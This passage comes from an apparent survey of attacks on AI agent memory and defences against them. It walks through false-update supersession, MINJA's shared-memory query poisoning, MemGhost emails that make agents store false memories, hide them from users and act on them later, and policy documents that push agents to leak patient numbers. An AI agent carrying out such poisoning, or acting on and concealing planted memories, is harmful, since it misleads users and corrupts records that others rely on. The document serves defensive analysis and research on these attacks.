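A document labelled as the latest is usually also labelled as correct, and neither paper fully separates the effects of the two labels. Zhang and colleagues came closest by deleting "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" from their template, one word at a time. Deleting "latest" caused the largest drop in attack success, from 97% to 91%, and most of the changes were within three points. The attack therefore does not depend on any one of these words, but newness may still matter, because a document without "latest" still describes the other sources as outdated. A better test would remove every reference to time and keep the claim to be correct, then do the reverse.

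Lu and colleagues varied the number of institutions from 5 to 25 and found little difference. They did not test a version with none, and they say the result does not show that authority makes the model trust the document.

The table offers some indirect evidence that claimed newness seems to work best as part of a plausible explanation of why the old answer no longer holds. Rewriting CorruptRAG's claim as prose raised success by 12–31 points, although both versions present it as equally new. AuthChain, which relies on evidence and authority, beat both versions of CorruptRAG with every model on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, the CorruptRAG template succeeded less often with two of the four models than PoisonedRAG's false answer on its own. This reading is tentative because the documents also differ in length and style.

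None of these experiments attacked an agent's own memory, where the attacks could work better or worse. A language model probably learned in training who hosted the first World Cup, but it has no independent knowledge of a company's expense limit, so a false correction to that limit has less prior knowledge to overcome. However, many memories store an extracted statement and discard the original text. If the extraction model reduces a persuasive story to "The expense limit is €5,000", the story is not available when someone later asks a question. The short statement can still do harm if the memory uses supersession.

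### How supersession removes the true record

The attacks described so far leave the true record where a later search could still find it. Supersession can remove it. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, sets out the process in detail for an agent memory built on database theory. With the earlier example, in which a true note gives an expense limit of €500 and an attacker adds one of €5,000, it goes roughly as follows:

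1. A language model turns the incoming text into a subject (employee expenses), a relation (limit without approval) and a value (€5,000).
2. The software looks for current records with the same subject and relation, and finds the true note.
3. It compares the two. The same value would count as a confirmation, but a different value for an overlapping period is a contradiction.
4. It picks a winner. The simplest rule, last-writer-wins, picks the record that arrived later.
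5. It marks the losing record as ended, or deletes it, and ordinary searches then cover only current records.

The true note is no longer among the records searched, so changing the scoring weights or k cannot bring it back. The same happens when a full store drops its oldest records, but here a single false note is enough.

Supersession is also harder to clean up. If a false note only outranked the true one, the true note moves back up as soon as an administrator deletes the false one. If the false note superseded the true one, deleting it leaves the memory with no current expense limit unless someone reinstates the old record.

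A recency term helps the attacker most when the false note matches the question badly, but supersession works only if the software recognises that the false and true notes are about the same thing. A note about a "travel allowance" might therefore be stored beside the true limit without replacing it. The extraction step can help the attacker by turning a remark buried in a long email into a clean statement with exactly the right subject and relation.

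Some systems ask a language model to decide which of two conflicting records to accept, and its answer can vary between attempts. Wang repeatedly gave a strong model the same contradictions at a setting that allows random variation. In systems that did not save the first verdict, consecutive attempts gave different verdicts 17–20% of the time. An attacker can therefore keep trying, while nobody normally rewrites the true note to defend it. If the model accepted a given false update 30% of the time, and each attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Wang's remedy is to save the verdict and reuse it for the same pair of records. That would stop exact repeats, but a slightly different claim would presumably get a new verdict.

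### When the latest statement is wrong

No study in this group measures supersession against a deliberate false update. *When Old Facts Return* comes closest by testing what happens when an agent rereads an outdated source. After storing the old and new values of its 130 facts, the author stored all the old statements again, though the new values were still the correct answers. The table compares results before and after this step. "Old value" means the answer contained the old value and not the new one.

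| Memory | Correct, before | Old value, before | Correct, after | Old value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 61.5% | 36.1% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Search results sorted by time | 50.8% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| Supersession | 98.5% | 0% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| Supersession with a guard | – | – | 97.7% | 0.8% |

The first two columns show why designers want supersession. Supersession was almost perfect when the latest statement was true, while plain search gave the old value more than a third of the time. Sorting by time also nearly eliminated old values, but the system attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. The author attributes this to recent records about other subjects crowding out the relevant ones.

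When the latest statement was wrong, supersession did much worse than plain search, which kept both values available and so gave the model a chance of choosing the right one. The software could not tell that the last statement was a repeat and not a change, and it would treat an attacker's statement the same way. A similar failure under attack is therefore a reasonable expectation, though the experiment does not establish how large it would be. The experiment was a single run with small models, and its author's company develops memory software.

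The author added the guard against reviving retired facts after seeing this failure, and tested it on the same cases, so 97.7% is probably optimistic. The guard could even help an attacker. If the false €5,000 has retired the true €500 and the finance team then restates the correct limit, the guard treats €500 as an old fact coming back and keeps €5,000.

The paper proves that no rule of this kind can solve the problem. Suppose a memory receives the value A, then B, then A again. In one history, the second A came from someone rereading an old file, and B is still correct. In the other, the company went back to A. If the memory has only the subject, the values and their order, it can't distinguish the two histories, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one.

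The same argument applies to a false update. A memory receives a limit of €500 and then one of €5,000. Either the finance team raised the limit or an attacker wrote the second note. No rule based only on the values and their order can distinguish these cases, and neither can a better language model given the same inputs. Distinguishing them requires evidence about where the change came from. The paper adds that this evidence can't be a phrase in the document itself, since a malicious source could then promote its own content by calling it a correction. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG use nearly this method.

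Another possible defence is to show the model both values. In a separate test on the same 130 facts, the author replaced the current value with a sentence giving the old value and the new one. Accuracy on genuine updates fell from 95.4% to 84.6%, and the share of answers with the old value rose from 0.8% to 14.6%. If the model behaved similarly after a false update, it would return the true, older value only about 15% of the time, and accuracy on genuine updates would still be nearly 11 points lower. A model told to question suspicious changes might do better, but the author did not test this.

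### Two clocks and a lying source

Like *LEDGER*, Wang's design keeps both a valid time and a recording time for every fact, but it also gives the recording time an end, when the memory stops treating the fact as current. In Wang's example, a patient, Alice, has been taking penicillin since March, and on 15 April another writer records that she takes amoxicillin. Under a last-writer-wins rule, amoxicillin becomes the current record. The software closes the penicillin record and adds a separate audit record of the replaced fact and how the conflict was settled. Ordinary searches skip audit records, but an administrator can still look up what the memory held on 1 April.

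This does help against a false update, because an invented date can't change the recording time and the true record survives. Wang tested the feature on questions chosen to exercise it from LoCoMo, a test of long-term conversational memory, and found that keeping the losing record raised accuracy by 86 percentage points. Wang also examined six existing agent memories and concluded that five of them, including Mem0, Letta and Zep, could permanently lose an overwritten fact. Wang reached no conclusion on this point for the sixth.

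However, storing both a valid time and a recording time does not reveal whether a source is lying. The source supplies the valid time itself, and under last-writer-wins an accurate recording time favours the attacker, because the false update is the later one. Wang's main experiments test conflicting and inconsistent writes but not a lying source. The two timestamps therefore mainly help with recovery, which begins only when somebody notices that the expense limit is wrong.

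Last-writer-wins is one of four rules that Wang describes for choosing between conflicting records. Another compares the confidence attached to each record, which helps only if an attacker can't get a high score by sounding certain. A third waits for outside confirmation, for instance from Alice's doctor, and the fourth applies a fixed policy, such as letting only an equally trusted source replace a fact. Confirmation is probably the safest rule for facts like a prescription or an expense limit, because the attacker would have to deceive a person as well as insert a false record. But it would be far too slow for every small change an agent records, and people who are constantly asked to confirm changes may start approving them without checking.

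## Does letting old memories fade protect against poisoning?

Temporal decay doesn't require a person to confirm every change, which is slow, or to notice a false record before it can be cleaned up. If every record loses score or trust as it ages, a poisoned record that nobody renews should eventually lose its influence. Decay also doesn't depend on a record's content, so an attacker can't get around it with persuasive wording.

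True records fade too, and they are usually older than the poisoned ones. When all records decay at the same rate, the defence uses the same arithmetic as the recency weighting that the attack exploits. Whether decay helps depends mostly on what happens to the true record while the poisoned one fades.

### Ageing the two expense notes

In the expense-limit example, the true note (€500) was 89 days old when the attacker added the false one (€5,000). Suppose first that both notes match an employee's question equally well and differ only in age. The false note is always 89 days younger, so it ranks higher whether the employee asks tomorrow or in three years. This holds for any decay curve that all records share and that only falls with age.

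Decay can help if the false note matches the question less well. Take the additive score with the example's original settings. After t days, the false note's recency value is 2^(−t/30), and the true note's is about 0.128 times that. The similarity margin is therefore

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1 − 0.128) × 2^(−t/30) ≈ 0.374 × 2^(−t/30)

The margin halves every 30 days, and the false note loses its lead once the margin is smaller than the note's similarity deficit. The table is for an attacker who writes the note only once.

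| Similarity deficit of the false note | Days until it loses its lead |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 27 |
| 0.10 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 157 |
| 0 | never |

Decay works best against careless attackers. An attacker who copies the true note and changes only the number has a deficit close to zero, and each halving of the deficit gains another 30 days.

With a deficit of 0.10, very fast and very slow decay both help. A half-life of seven days shortens the false note's lead from 57 days to about 15, but an attacker can counter this by rewriting the note every two weeks. A half-life of 90 days lengthens the lead to about 98 days. With a half-life above roughly 232 days, the false note never takes the lead, because decay that slow nearly switches off the recency preference and leaves the two recency values too close together.

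If the system multiplies similarity by recency, a false note keeps its advantage over an older true one as both age, because only the difference between their ages matters. A false note with a similarity of 0.76, against 0.86 for the true one, scores about 6.9 times as high both on the day it arrives and a year later.

### What an exclusion threshold does

Some designs go further and exclude a record once its trust falls below a threshold. Suppose every note starts with the same trust, trust has a half-life of 30 days, and the system ignores any note with less than half its starting trust. The system starts ignoring the true note 30 days after the finance team wrote it. For the next 59 days, it has no expense limit to retrieve. Then the false note arrives, and for 30 days it is the only limit the system can retrieve.

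A lower threshold keeps both the true note and the false one for longer. If the threshold is a sixteenth of the starting trust, each note lasts 120 days. The two then overlap for 31 days before the true note disappears, leaving the false note alone for another 89. In general, if every note lasts L days, the false note is alone in memory for L days or 89 days, whichever is shorter. That period is short only if the threshold excludes notes almost at once, in which case the memory would hold almost nothing.

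Exclusion does more damage here than a low ranking, because a larger k can't bring an excluded note back into the prompt.

### When ageing works in the defender's favour

These results change if genuine records keep arriving. Suppose the finance team restates the limit on the first of every month. A false note with identical wording still ranks first when it arrives, but only until the next restatement. Decay then ranks the newer, true record above the false note, and the attacker has to write the note again to return it to first place.

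A false note is less likely to rank first if it matches the query less well than the genuine statements do. If its match score is 0.10 lower, then under the additive score it can rank first only when the latest genuine statement is more than about 11.5 days old, so weekly restatements would prevent this. The protection comes from the genuine writes, and the exact decay rate matters less.

Some facts are renewed this way without extra work. A customer's delivery address may appear on every order, and a monitoring system may report a server's status every minute. But an expense limit can go a year without anyone restating it, so it would need scheduled confirmation from a trusted source. Retrieving a note should not count as confirmation, because it would renew a false note just as readily.

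Decay also helps if suspicious records fade faster than others. If the false note has a half-life of seven days and the true one has a half-life of 365, the true note overtakes the false one in less than two days at equal similarity, under either scoring formula. This defence depends on identifying suspicious records correctly, because a mistake would make the true note fade faster instead.

### A prediction of "self-healing"

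*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* set out to test decay as a defence. Its agent answers questions about patient records and uses one memory shared by all hospital staff. The attack is the patient-number swap of Dong and colleagues. The researchers predicted that fading trust would weaken older poisoned entries, so the attack would succeed less often as ordinary questions came in, an effect they called "self-healing".

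Their defence gives each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks of the agent's code and answer and a search for known attack phrases. It stores only entries that score high enough. When it later retrieves entries, it lowers their trust scores according to age, excludes those below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust combined.

The researchers ran 101 poison queries against this defence with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory check. They scored between 0 and 0.4, and the defence rejected all of them. An earlier filter had probably stopped most of the other attacks. Because the memory stayed empty, temporal decay had no entries to act on.

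With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 of 151 candidates and accepted the other 82. All 82 had a trust score of exactly 1.0, and 54 of them were poison. The researchers then simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, which filtered out none of them.

Neither run is much evidence about decay. An entry that starts at 1.0 takes one half-life to reach 0.5, so the entries may have been too young to have faded that far. The main text gives no half-life or decay rate. A longer run might not have helped either. Poisoned and genuine entries of the same age and starting trust fade at the same rate, so poison would have remained about two-thirds of the memory until all 82 entries crossed the threshold at about the same time. The study didn't measure attack success as the entries aged, so its prediction is untested.

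The runs do show how much a decay defence depends on the starting score. Decay can remove an entry that the first check already scored low, but it can't correct a check that gives a poisoned entry the maximum score. The check in this study could even compare the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which few deployed systems could do.

### Genuine records as a defence

The same study found that simply having genuine records already in the memory had a much stronger effect. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers first added six genuine entries, four about general health questions and two about the patient under attack, success fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

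The six entries competed with the poison for the three places in the prompt and also showed the model how to handle the patient's number correctly. With ten retrieved memories instead of three, and four attack queries instead of two, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% against GPT-4o-mini and 27% against Llama.

The 6.67% figure is not a reliable general estimate. The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, though with 50 versions of the attack's wording, and the number of runs is unclear because 6.67% of 50 is not a whole number. The agent also searched its memory by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The question mentioned only the first patient's number, so genuine entries about that patient were closer to it than poisoned entries, which also contained the second patient's number and an instruction. A search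 by embeddings could rank them differently.

The direction of the effect is still a problem for decay, because if genuine records protect a memory, removing old ones also removes that protection. With a 30-day half-life and a threshold of half the starting trust, all six entries would have dropped out after a month unless the staff had asked similar questions since. A later attacker would then face a nearly empty memory. No experiment in the study combines decay with the pre-filled memory, so this is an inference from two separate results.

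### Does a planted memory weaken as the conversation moves on?

Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, tested a different kind of ageing, in an agent that remembers pictures as well as text. Their attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the model describes something else. In one scenario, a user with a dairy allergy shares a photo of pasta with Parmesan, the agent records the dish as a bowl of fruit, and it later tells the user that the dish is safe.

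The researchers varied how many ordinary turns of conversation came between the planted image and the question about it. They used GPT-4o-mini, one set of conversations and two memory systems. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Turns in between | NGMemory | UniversalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% |

Distance did not reliably weaken the attack, and the systems retrieved the planted memory 95–100% of the time at every distance. Bouzidi and colleagues describe UniversalRAG as increasingly vulnerable with distance, but their figures show success rising steadily only in a comparison condition that used the attacker's intended image undisguised. For the actual attack, success fell before it rose. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per result, so a 20-point difference may be only four answers.

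The paper concludes that defenders cannot rely on ageing, but its experiment suggests only that a planted memory won't fade just because the conversation has moved on. Both memory systems rank by similarity and have no recency term, so nothing in them decayed. Six turns may also take only a few minutes, during which a 30-day half-life would have almost no effect.

### Fading only the suspicious records

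Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe DREAM, a defence that fades records selectively. Each record has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity score. The weights change during repair cycles that run while the agent is idle:

1. The software adds a little random noise to every record's embedding.
2. It compares the disturbed embedding with the original and with the average of the whole memory, and turns the results into a stability score.
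3. It treats a record as suspicious if its stability score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.
4. Suspicious records lose weight, and stable records that have contributed to successful tasks regain it.

Each round of fading multiplies a record's weight by e^(−λ), where

λ = λ₀ · (1 + k · s) · (1 − c)

Here λ₀ is the basic decay rate, s is the record's suspicion score, c is its past usefulness, and k (not the number of retrieved records here) sets how much suspicion speeds up the decay. With the patient-record agent's settings (λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10), a fully suspicious record with no past usefulness keeps about 1% of its weight after one round. The formula doesn't use calendar time, so an old record that remains stable and useful can keep its full weight.

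With GPT-5.4-mini and a set of intensive-care records, DREAM reduced the success rate of AgentPoison, in which the attacker inserts records directly, from 100% to 2.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. DREAM also reduced the success rate of Dong and colleagues' query-only attack from 90.7% to 1.6%. It was less effective on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the same attack still succeeded 12% of the time. A language model that screened the retrieved memories reduced that rate to zero.

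Some results from Liu and colleagues' tests of DREAM's settings are harder to explain. With the patient-record agent, attack success was 2.1% at a basic decay rate of 0.6, about 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.5% at 0.9. A defence that fails at middle settings would be hard to set up safely for a new memory, because the operator doesn't know which records are poisoned and so can't measure attack success.

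Restoring the weight of genuine records matters as much as reducing the weight of bad ones. When the researchers switched recovery off, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 67.4%, slightly below that of the undefended agent. One likely reason is that the suspicion test is relative. If stability scores were normally distributed, about 21% of the records in a clean memory would fall below the threshold in each cycle. Under the published rules, a stable record also regains weight only if its usefulness score is above 0.5, so a genuine record that nobody has asked about, such as an expense limit, might fade too. In the paper's plotted runs, however, genuine records stayed close to full weight.

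The stability test uses only embeddings, which is a more serious problem for the expense example. A false note that copies the true one but changes €500 to €5,000 would have nearly the same embedding, and so nearly the same stability score. DREAM would tend to keep both notes or fade both. Its usefulness score might eventually separate them, but only if the system detects that a task based on the false limit went wrong.

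Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the test could design records to pass it, but they consider this unlikely because current attacks assume limited access. That seems optimistic, since the method is published. An attacker could try out candidate records on a similar embedding model without seeing inside the target system, although the results might not carry over perfectly.

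### What uniform decay costs when nobody attacks

A defence that runs all the time also affects answers to ordinary questions. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of retrieving news passages for 897 questions about time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers. With plain similarity search, 45.0% of the answers were correct. Adding a decay that favoured recent passages reduced this to 38.1%, and the share of questions with the right passage among the top five fell from 34.1% to 20.0%.

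The recent passages were often about the wrong period. When the researchers measured age from the date the question was about rather than from the present, accuracy rose to 48.8%. That version used the correct date from the dataset. A more realistic version, which tried to extract the date from the question, found one only 37.8% of the time and reached 45.9% accuracy.

Decay can improve retrieval when recent events help predict the next ones. On a set of political events, a suitable decay rate raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.556 to 0.608. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. The best rate depended heavily on the kind of fact. For hospital records, diagnoses worked best with no decay, while laboratory results worked best with a rate 50 times that of prescriptions and vital signs. The slower rate for vital signs is odd, because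 Syed and colleagues elsewhere use them as an example of facts that should decay very quickly. The hospital data covered only 100 patients.

Agrawal and Babu (2026), in *Incident Memory*, found a similar cost in a memory for engineers who deal with system failures. They measured what share of the top five results was relevant, on a controlled benchmark of 1,000 facts:

| Decay | Relevant results in the top five |
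|---|---|
| Same half-life for every fact | 39.4% |
| None | 45.7% |
| Half-life set by type of fact | 53.2% |

The types in the last row have half-lives of five years, two years, 90 days and seven days. Facts about a database's structure, for instance, get five years, and notes about a single incident get seven days. Simple rules assign each fact a type when the memory stores it.

Neither study tested an attack, but their results support the same conclusion as the expense calculations. An expense limit is more like a diagnosis than a laboratory result, so a long half-life suits it on grounds of accuracy alone, and would also help protect it from a newer false note. Agrawal and Babu multiply similarity by decay. Under their formula, a false note 89 days newer than the true one would need at least 97% of the true note's similarity to win with a five-year half-life, but only 13% with a 30-day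 half-life. The protection comes from letting the true note fade less, and it does nothing against a false note that matches the question equally well.

Types also give attackers a new target. A false fact placed in the five-year class would stay in memory for years, so the rules that assign types should not rely on wording that an outsider controls.

### Expiry dates and revocation

Decay gradually reduces a record's influence, using age as a rough guide to whether the record still holds. An expiry date is more specific. If the company reviews its expense limit every January, the memory can mark the true note as valid until 31 December and give it full weight for the whole period. During that time the false note would gain no advantage from being newer, although the two notes would still compete on similarity. When the date passes, the system should ask the finance team for the current limit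 instead of silently doing without one.

*Chronofy* includes a check of this kind, which requests new data when the oldest evidence behind an answer has decayed too far. In the news test, the check caught 84 of the model's 341 confident but wrong answers. But overall it separated right from wrong answers slightly worse than chance, which Syed and colleagues attribute partly to the test's preselected passages. Such a check would also pass yesterday's false expense note, because the note is fresh.

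Expiry has other gaps. An attacker who can set the expiry date will choose a distant one, so the server should set it according to the type of fact. When several facts on a topic are unexpired, *Incident Memory* returns only the newest of each type, which reduced the share of stale results to zero, compared with 36% for a simple wiki-style store. Under attack, the same rule would return the false expense limit, because it is newer, and hide the true one.

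Revocation withdraws a particular record because somebody has found it to be false or no longer trusts its source. It doesn't depend on age, so it can remove a day-old false note and keep a five-year-old true one. The table compares how long the false note in the expense example would outrank the true one if its similarity were 0.10 lower. The figures are derived. The last two rows assume a score with no recency preference, so the false note ranks first only if it matches the question better than the true one.

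| Rule | How long the false limit leads | What happens to the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared decay, added to similarity | About 57 days | It returns to first place |
| Shared decay, multiplied by similarity | Indefinitely | It stays behind |
| Exclusion at half the starting trust | 30 days | The system has already excluded it |
| Expiry date, no recency preference | Not at all | It leads until its own expiry date |
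| Revocation, no recency preference | Not at all | It leads throughout |

The results in the last two rows are due to the missing recency preference. Revocation matters when the false note still ranks higher, for example because its wording is closer to the question. It then ends the attack on the day somebody discovers the note, which may be sooner than decay with any sensible half-life would. If nobody discovers the note, revocation achieves nothing, but decay still has some value as a fallback for facts that genuine sources regularly renew.

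As with supersession, withdrawing the false note restores the true limit only if the true limit is still in memory. Lowering an old record's rank, or archiving it where an administrator can restore it, is therefore safer than deleting it.

The false note's content can also survive in records that the agent derived from it. Suppose that 20 days after the attack, the agent approves a claim for €3,000 and stores a summary saying that the company allows claims up to €5,000. Revoking the original note leaves this summary in place unless the memory system has kept the summary's provenance and can trace it back to the note. Decay works even less well, because the summary is 20 days younger than the note and so lasts 20 days longer under a shared exclusion threshold. Any later summary that repeats the limit starts again at age zero.

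## What does separating tenants stop, and what does it leave open?

Decay, expiry and revocation deal with a false note after it has entered the same memory as the true one. Tenant isolation works earlier, by keeping other tenants' notes, however new, out of the victim's part of the memory. But it doesn't stop the victim's own agent or a colleague from putting a false note there, and several recent attacks work this way.

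### An ordinary user of a shared memory

MINJA is the clearest case for isolation. In this attack, Dong and colleagues redirected an agent from one patient's records to another's. The agents they attacked store each question with the reasoning it produced, and later retrieve similar cases as worked examples. The attacker's first question contains the false explanation for the redirection.

The attacker then repeats the question several times, leaving out a little more of the explanation each time. Eventually the stored question looks like one any user might ask, but the stored reasoning still contains the redirection. When the victim asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record and imitates it.

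For most tasks, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded on average 57% of the time with one set of hospital records and 90% with another. It succeeded 69% of the time on multiple-choice questions, and 77% or 99% of the time with a shopping agent, depending on the model. These memories ranked records by similarity alone. Ranking by recency too would probably help the attacker, who can write to the memory just before the victim uses it. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason why decay would not stop MINJA, though they did not test it.

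The attack needs a memory that attacker and victim share. If each user had a separate memory, the planted records would stay in the attacker's, and the success rate should fall to zero as long as the separation held. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still take over the victim's account. They did not test this either, and taking over an account is much harder than asking a few questions.

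### Levels of separation

Operators can separate tenants in roughly three ways:

- **Separate databases.** Each tenant has its own database and credentials, so a badly written query still can't reach another tenant's records.
- **Separate indexes or namespaces.** Tenants share a database, but each search covers only one tenant's section of it.
- **One shared index with a filter.** Every record has a tenant label, and the software admits only records with the right label.

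Stronger separation costs more. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, note that copying everything for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants, even if most of them rarely use the system. They separate the data but share the language models, which is safe if only permitted records enter the prompt. With 50 tenants and four models, this requires four model services instead of 200. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, Amazon recommends separate indexes or namespace filters.

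Separating users in a shared index depends on every search filtering by user, so Elastic enforces the filter inside the database. Each user has a key that limits searches to that user's records and records with no user label. Elastic includes unlabelled records so that everyone can see a shared product catalogue. The application repeats the filter in case someone misconfigures the key. If an attacker could get an unlabelled record into one of these indexes, it would appear in every user's memory, a risk Elastic does not discuss.

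Preventing poisoning also requires more attention to writes than preventing leaks does. A read filter relies on each record's ownership label, so if the client can choose the label, an attacker can mark a false note as the victim's and the victim's filter will admit it. The server has to attach the label when a record arrives and refuse later changes to it. Arceo and Narsing list unchangeable ownership labels among their design's assumptions.

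### Filtering before or after the search

With a shared index, the software can apply the tenant filter before or after it picks the top k records. Both orders hide other tenants' records, but they can give very different answers.

Suppose the company with the €500 expense limit shares an index with a travel agency. The true note is 90 days old and has a similarity of 0.86 to an employee's question. Under the earlier settings (similarity weighted at 0.7, recency at 0.3, and a half-life of 30 days), it scores 0.64. The travel agency has written 40 notes about expense claims today. Their similarity to the question is only 0.60, but because they are new, each scores 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. Assume nothing else scores above 0.64.

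| Order of operations | What the search selects | What the employee's agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 overall, then filter | Ten travel-agency notes | Nothing |
| Top 50 overall, then filter | 40 travel-agency notes and the company's best ten | The true limit and nine other notes |
| Filter, then top 10 | The company's best ten notes | The true limit and nine other notes |

In the first row, the employee no longer gets the answer, although no data leaks. Recency is the cause, since the true note would have ranked first on similarity alone. Any note written today needs a similarity of only about 0.49 to outrank it. This can happen without the travel agency intending any harm, but an attacker with an account could also do it deliberately.

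Filtering late can also help an attack inside the company. Suppose a day-old false note in the company's memory matches the question as well as the true one. The false note scores about 0.90 and makes the overall top ten with nine travel-agency notes, but the true note does not. After filtering, the agent receives only the false limit. If the software had filtered first, the agent would have received both limits and could at least have noticed the conflict.

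Arceo and Narsing explain that filtering after the search still prevents leaks, but in a large collection other tenants' documents take up places in the top k. They recommend databases that filter during the search. Selecting more candidates before filtering, as in the table's second row, is a weaker remedy. It works here because the travel agency wrote 40 notes, but it would fail with 50 or more.

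### The tenant's identity

A filter also needs the identity of the tenant making the request. Some designs might let the model supply this, for example as an argument when it calls a search tool. But the model reads emails and web pages that strangers write, and a sentence in one of them could cause it to name a different tenant. An instruction in the prompt to use only the current user's memory has the same weakness, because the model may not follow it.

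The server should instead take the identity from the user's login. In Arceo and Narsing's system, an authentication service issues a signed token, and the server uses it to decide which records the search may cover. Nothing in the conversation can change the token. Microsoft applies the same principle to its own products, stating that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

Background jobs need the same care. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with the agent's credentials, which may allow more access than the user's. A nightly job that uses an administrator's key to summarise everyone's conversations could write one tenant's false statement into another tenant's memory, even if every user-facing search had a correct filter.

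### Tests of isolation

The published tests suggest that isolation works when the software applies it consistently. Arceo and Narsing found that searches without access control leaked another tenant's data in 98–100% of probes, and that their controls eliminated the leaks. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared a filter in application code with one in the database engine. A bug caused the application filter to leak in two of 1,000 queries, while the database filter leaked in none. This result shows how such a bug can arise, but is weak evidence of how common such bugs are.

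In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026), no attack prompt obtained data from another tenant. Elastic reports no leaks over 168 questions, but nobody was attacking the system, and the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.8%.

In all four cases, the developers tested their own design. They measured whether one tenant could read another's data, but poisoning depends on whether one tenant can write to another's memory. Independent tests of either kind of access seem to be lacking, so the case for isolation as a defence against MINJA rests mainly on reasoning about the design.

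### What the victim's own agent stores

Isolation doesn't change how a memory system ranks or replaces records within one tenant. A day-old false note in the company's own memory has the same similarity margin over the true one as it would without isolation.

Supersession also still helps the attacker. When a new statement contradicts an old one, Elastic's agent classifies it as either a change in the fact or a denial that the fact was ever true. It gives a change full confidence and a denial slightly less. A false note that the expense limit had risen to €5,000 would look like a change. An employee's reply that the limit had never been €5,000 would count as a denial, so the correction could start with less confidence than the false note. Elastic hides the old record rather than deleting it, so it can be recovered.

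An attacker can get a false note into the victim's partition without an account. Every attack in MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, happens inside one tenant, where the agent saves the attacker's text with the victim's permissions.

Dash and colleagues tested two personal assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same language model. Multiplying their rates for storage and for later influence gives the share of all attempts that achieved both:

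| How the content enters memory | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Text tells the agent to remember something | 8% | 37% |
| The same, but it takes effect after a routine "yes" from the user | 9% | 70% |
| A repeated claim ends up in a summary | 5% | 59% |
| A false fact fits the agent's policy on what to save | 0.5% | 27% |
| A made-up record describes a past task | 4% | 26% |
| The agent turns a task into a reusable procedure | Not supported | 36% |

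The difference between the agents comes from how freely they use memory. HERMES saves more, and it puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests a search. A false expense limit stored in HERMES might therefore not need a recency advantage, because it would be in the prompt anyway.

However, OpenClaw's low figures are not very reassuring. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a single email to attack OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases. With Claude Code's development kit and Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was 71.4%. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session.

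The emails came from MemGhost, a language model trained on a local imitation of a personal assistant. The attacker never saw the victim's agent and got only one attempt. The higher success rate could be due to the better-crafted text, the different model or the real mail server, and the two studies aren't enough to tell which. Each test case included a later question about the false memory's subject, so the figures apply to cases where that subject comes up.

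Tenant isolation has no effect on any of this, because the victim's own agent writes the false memory and the server correctly labels it as the victim's. The attack also worked when the agent kept its memories in Mem0's vector store instead of ordinary files.

### Documents from a colleague

A company usually wants its employees to share some memory, because an expense limit isn't useful if only the person who wrote it can retrieve it. Anyone who can upload a document to that memory can influence everyone else's agents. In one form of this attack, which Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call "semantic norm drift", the attacker uploads one document that looks like company policy to encourage agents to include customer or patient numbers in reports where they don't belong.

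The researchers tested 70 such documents, one at a time, in a memory that held 90 genuine ones. Three agents used this memory to produce a report. With gpt-oss-20b, the planted document raised the share of outputs containing forbidden numbers by 69 percentage points on average. Across five fairly small open models, the average ranged from 51 to 69 points. These averages leave out five documents for which gpt-oss-20b included the numbers without prompting.

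Safety filters caught few of the documents. According to the paper's summary, four classifiers detected nothing, but in the detailed results this was true of only two, one of which was trained on memory poisoning. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents at upload. A company using that classifier would have been warned in some cases, but not in most.

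Ahad and colleagues also simulated 20 sessions for the 14 most effective documents. The share of outputs without forbidden numbers fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. The search had no recency term, so the simulation did not test decay. But the system wrote the agents' reports back into memory, where they could serve as new examples of the bad practice.

Giving each employee a separate memory would stop the document from spreading, but it would also stop the genuine expense policy from spreading. It would be better to let everyone read the shared policies but let only the finance team write them. An attacker could still write to them through the finance team's own accounts, or through any agent that writes on the team's behalf.

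### Smaller partitions

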